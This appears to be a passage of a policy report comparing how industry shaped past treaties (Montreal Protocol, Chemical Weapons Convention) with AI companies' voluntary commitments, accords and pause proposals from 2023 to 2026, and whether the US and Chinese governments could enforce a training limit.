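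American producers had changed their position just before the second set of talks. In September 1986 their lobby group, and then DuPont, announced support for international limits. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, but the companies also had commercial reasons. After a lawsuit by an environmental group, the US Environmental Protection Agency had to decide on new CFC rules by November 1987. If American producers were going to face limits anyway, they wanted foreign competitors to face them too. DuPont could also hope to sell the replacements, and CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

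This support had limits. DuPont wanted to cap the growth of CFCs, but the protocol halved their use. European producers still resisted, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that some of their executives sat on national delegations. DuPont agreed to stop making CFCs only in March 1988, days after an international panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere. Companies therefore probably delayed limits on CFCs for years, and American companies then helped shorten the final negotiation.

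The Chemical Weapons Convention required companies to admit inspectors to ordinary factories, because a plant that makes pesticides might also make ingredients for nerve gas. Companies worried about trade secrets, but they also wanted to distance themselves from the trade that had supplied Iraq with Western chemicals for its weapons in the 1980s. At a conference in Canberra in September 1989, industry representatives told governments that they supported a ban on chemical weapons.

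Companies also let governments carry out trial inspections at working plants. Negotiators used the results to write rules for "managed access". These rules let a site cover equipment or switch off screens during some inspections, for example, as long as it shows in another way that it is not breaking the treaty. AI inspectors would need similar rules to check a training run without seeing the model's weights.

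It is unclear whether the industry's help shortened those talks, which still took more than eight years. Its effect on US approval is clearer. The Chemical Manufacturers Association warned the Senate that staying out of the convention could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports, because members would restrict trade with outsiders. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 with seven votes to spare, five days before it took effect.

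Industry hindered talks to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American drug companies feared that visits to their laboratories would expose trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, after six and a half years of talks, partly for that reason.

AI developers have more to lose than DuPont did. OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their revenue from frontier models and have no safer substitute to sell, although they could keep selling existing models under a limit on training. They share DuPont's interest in rules that also bind foreign competitors, which favors an international limit over a national one.

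### Company promises from 2023 to 2025

AI companies have made voluntary promises much faster than states sign treaties. On 4 May 2023, the White House called the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to a meeting. Eleven weeks later, these four companies and three others promised to test models before release, protect the weights of unreleased models and help people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

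In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores rely on what companies have disclosed, so some may have better security than they have described.

The promises that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 came closer to a restraint agreement. Each company promised to define the risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep those risks below its own thresholds. One of the companies was Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Governments had announced the Seoul summit six and a half months earlier, at Bletchley Park, but it isn't public when work on the text began.

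The companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their thresholds. By March, 20 companies had signed, but METR counted only 12 with a published policy. A company could also weaken its policy later. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

The European Union's code of practice took longer. Drafting began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, and the final text appeared in July 2025, ten weeks after its deadline. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those with the most capable models must assess severe risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and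 security, and no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories. The European Commission could not fine developers under the AI Act until August 2026, so the code has a short record of enforcement.

### What companies agreed within weeks in 2026

In September 2026 American companies moved faster still. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a joint standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei called on 12 September for the industry to slow down, and that the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

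Seventeen days later, President Trump signed an accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia. These include all five leading American developers. The companies promised internal controls and monitoring, an independent auditor, and a board committee at each company to review the audit reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

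The accord set no limit on training. Trump called it "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to watch over it, but on the same day he promised never to stifle the technology's growth. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

Companies also began admitting outside evaluators. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for competitors, and compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports.

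OpenAI followed in mid-November by making arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Previously, OpenAI had mostly given outside testers early versions of particular models. The new arrangements let evaluators see more of how a company works, which would help anyone checking a limit on training. But each company made its own terms, and neither gave the evaluators power to stop a training run.

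AI companies have already faced a government request to pause a line of research. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies to pause this research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

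On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The two companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They did not announce a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Google did not sign, though VandeHei reports that Google had told the government of similar but less extensive progress.

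Two competitors and a government had therefore agreed within weeks on what to keep secret, and the accord gave officials some leverage. In a statement the same day, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, reminded the companies that the accord committed them to act responsibly, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). However, the companies gave up little by agreeing to secrecy, because they depend on the same encryption as everyone else. They would give up much more by stopping work on their next models. No outsider has confirmed that they kept even these promises.

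| Agreement | Counted from | Time taken | Companies | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | First meeting | 11 weeks | 7, later 16 | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Bletchley summit | 6.5 months | 16, later 20 | Only above thresholds each company sets |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Start of drafting | 9 months | About two dozen at first | None fixed in advance |
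| White House accord, 2026 | Amodei's essay | 17 days | 6 | None |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Amodei's essay | 5 weeks | 1 | None |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Amodei's essay | About 9 weeks | 1 | None |
| Statement on encryption, 2026 | NSA request | Weeks, exact date unknown | 2 | None |

The only agreement in the table that could stop a training run lets each company decide when it applies. A fixed limit on training would be harder to agree on, so the times in the table are a poor guide to how long one would take to negotiate.

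### Company leaders on a coordinated pause

Several company leaders have said that they would slow down or stop under certain conditions.

| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI's charter | OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building human-level AI first, and help it instead |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Would support a pause if every other company and country joined |
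| 12 September 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow down, with coordination among democracies and then with China |
| 29 September 2026 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | OpenAI is pacing its progress, which sometimes means not training a model |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one |
| 30 November 2026 | Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of safeguards before each new threshold |
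| 30 November 2026 | Hassabis | Backs a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control |

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the three November statements and notes that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk also supported the direction of Amodei's September essay. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he launched xAI a few months later. Amodei now says that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about making later ones safe.

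Slowing down is different from a full pause, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. METR found that AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would last about half to four-fifths of one doubling. Anthropic has also unilaterally delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks.

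A company that will pause only if its competitors do has to estimate how likely they are to join. Suppose it gains *B* if every company pauses and loses *L* if it pauses but at least one competitor carries on, both compared with not pausing. If *q* is the chance that all the others pause, pausing is worthwhile when *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, or

*q* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

If *n* companies are involved and each of the others pauses independently with probability *p*, the probability that all the others pause is *q* = *p*^(*n* − 1). When the possible gain and loss are equal, *q* must exceed one half.

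| Companies | Confidence needed in each competitor if *L* = *B* | If *L* = 3*B* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 American developers | 84% | 93% |
| 11 American and Chinese developers | 93% | 97% |

A conditional pause can therefore fail even if every company would prefer it to a race. A company might still pause if one small competitor continued, which would lower these thresholds. Embedded evaluators could also help by confirming that a company had stopped, but Alibaba currently has no reason to rely on evaluators that Anthropic chose. A legal requirement would give each company more reason to expect the others to stop, and Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply.

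### Whether governments can bind their developers

The US government has already stopped a company from offering its models. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

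Much of this system is secret. VandeHei reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This shows that Washington can act quickly, but secret decisions would do little to reassure Beijing that American companies were keeping to a limit.

The US government has less power over training than over release. Export law controls who may receive a technology, so a company could probably train a model inside the United States and keep it there without breaking that law. An October 2023 order by President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A lasting ban would probably need an act of Congress. In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress to consider letting the government block training as well as releases. But the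 current administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

China also has clearer rules for releasing models than for training them. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to register their models and pass a security assessment. The rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

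Chinese officials can also use informal pressure, which companies find hard to refuse. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before it was due. It would have been the largest listing in history. State bodies hold small "golden shares" in parts of Alibaba and ByteDance that give them a say in how those businesses are run. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Officials could probably stop a training run within days of learning about it.

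Both governments can therefore act against a developer faster than they could ratify a treaty. But they might be less willing to do so for a deal that helped a rival than in response to a perceived threat to themselves, especially since Trump wants to preserve the American lead.

### Where companies could save time and where they could block a deal

Companies could save the most time before and after the formal negotiation. Their engineers know how to measure training compute and which records would reveal a hidden training run, so they could help design inspections, as chemical companies did. Companies could also keep to an agreed limit while legislatures considered the agreement. For the bilateral arms agreements, the median time from signature to entry into force was 11 months. At the recent rate measured by METR, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about eightfold in that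 time if developers carried on as before.

Investors make such restraint harder. OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to convince Wall Street that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Competitors may also suspect that a slowdown would favour whoever proposed it. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei made his proposal. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford its requirements more easily than small ones.

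People inside the leading developers already worry about the antitrust risk, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Distrust is another obstacle. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, thinks few people trust either the industry or the safety advocates who come from it, which makes it harder for governments to adopt a plan the companies wrote.

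The companies' lobbying has not always matched their calls for regulation. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models, and the governor vetoed it that September. In August 2025, Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who opposed strict AI rules. Fifteen months later, Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's call for shared limits. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that their proposals varied and lacked clear rules.

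Companies also disagree about what Washington should offer Beijing. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI. In testimony to the US Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China and has lobbied against export controls. If Beijing asked for chips in return for a limit on training, Anthropic would probably oppose the concession and Nvidia would probably support it.

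The members of the Montreal Protocol used companies' expertise without letting companies decide the limits. After signing the treaty, they set up expert panels that included engineers from companies that made or used CFCs. The panels assessed which uses of CFCs could end and how soon, and governments then decided how far to tighten the treaty. In June 1990, less than three years after signing up to a 50% cut, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. Engineers from AI companies could advise on a training limit in the same way, but their employers are unlikely to have a promising substitute for frontier AI that would make them as willing to accept tighter limits as the CFC companies were.
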